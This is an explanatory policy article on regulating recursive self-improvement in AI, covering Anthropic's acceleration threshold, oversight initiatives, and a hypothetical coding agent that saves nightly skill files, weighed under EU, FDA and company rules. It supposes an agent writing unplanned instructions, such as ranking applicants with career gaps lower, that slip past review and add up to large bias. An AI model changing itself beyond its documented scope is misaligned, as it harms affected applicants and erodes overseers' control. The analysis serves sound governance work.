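On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected acceleration across models. Zinner thinks this rule makes sense because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the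 decision.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI-generated ideas. Outsiders can see that a company is progressing faster, but without these figures they have little basis for attributing this to AI.

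### Routine development or recursive self-improvement

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. It has started an initiative to develop oversight and control mechanisms for systems capable of recursive self-improvement, with an initial grant of $875,000. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs the Institute's AI security research, distinguishes two questions: how routine AI development differs from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

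It is useful to keep these questions apart because the same model can be used in very different ways. By the definitions used here, an engineer who asks a model to fix a training script and then reviews the result is doing routine development. If a model instead revises how it selects its own training data, an automatic test accepts the revision, and the next version inherits the new method, the process has the structure of recursion. Only a swap test could show that the new method is better, but the process needs closer monitoring even before that test, because no person reviews a change that affects all later training.

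A vague definition could also cover too much. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. But it warns that fear of runaway self-improvement could lead to rules against using AI to improve AI, which has long been normal practice. An acceleration threshold does not distinguish runaway self-improvement from this normal practice, since a company could double its rate of progress with people in control of every decision.

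### An agent that saves skill files every night

Suppose a company deploys a coding agent whose weights never change. Each night the agent reviews its work and writes skill files, and a fixed script keeps the files that help the agent pass a set of tests. The agent is learning, and if the files also help with new bugs, it is improving itself. It modifies its own design only when a file changes how it works in general. Several rules are straightforward to apply to this case.

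| Rule | Answer for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| EU definition | It is an AI system, and very probably an adaptive one |
| EU substantial modification | A new assessment is not required unless its use is high-risk |
| FDA | The rules do not apply, because it is not a medical device |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google thresholds | Saving the files does not in itself meet any of them |

The agent can be adaptive under the EU's definition even though its weights are fixed, because the definition concerns the whole system. The fixed weights matter more under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a company that modifies another company's model should normally take on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Writing text files uses no training computation,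 so it would not meet that threshold.

EU law is less clear if the same kind of agent ranks job applicants. The agent might find that employers rarely hire people with long career gaps, and save an instruction to rank such applicants lower. If the provider's documentation allowed only files about reading different CV formats, the new file is unplanned, and it is a substantial modification if it affects compliance. It may well do so, because the agent may be learning from its own earlier rankings. But if the documentation states only that the agent "will learn new screening skills", it is doubtful that the provider fixed the change in advance. If such a broad description were enough, the exemption would cover almost anything.

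Small changes can also add up to a large one. If each night's file lowers one group's selection rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate will fall by 20 points in 200 nights. Comparing each version with the previous day's would not reveal this drop, so an assessor has to compare the current system with the version in the last conformity assessment.

It may also be unclear who made the modification. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the legal duties of its provider. Here the original provider built the mechanism, the customer supplied the experience, and the agent wrote the file. Only people and organisations have duties under the Act, so drawing the system boundary around the agent would not settle whether the original provider or the customer is responsible.

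Suppose the agent is part of an FDA-regulated device that guides ultrasound scans, and it saves files of advice on positioning the probe for different patients. The manufacturer could use a change control plan if the plan specified the kinds of advice the agent may save and the tests each file must pass. A plan that let the agent save whatever seemed useful would be too open-ended to test in advance. FDA rules would still cover the files if the model's weights stayed fixed, because the files could affect the device's safety.

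The company rules are least clear when skill files together make an agent much more capable. Google normally checks for major new capabilities after a post-training run, a later stage of training that changes the model, but the agent's nightly skill files involve no such run. Google also counts versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training, so the agent would still count as using the same model after a year of new files. Yet changes outside the model's weights can greatly improve an agent, as they did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

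Google tries to account for this by testing models with the scaffolds that people are likely to build around them, and by monitoring the models after release. The success of this approach depends on how well its testers anticipate what an agent will write for itself. OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, including important ones used only inside the company. However, it sets no number of saved files or size of gain at which a deployed agent must be evaluated again.

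If the agent works on AI research inside Anthropic, its files could contribute to the acceleration the company measures, but their effect would be hard to separate from the effects of better models and more computing power. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI-development activities and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. A file that changes how the agent trains new models would presumably belong in those logs, while a note about a programmer's preferred code style might not.
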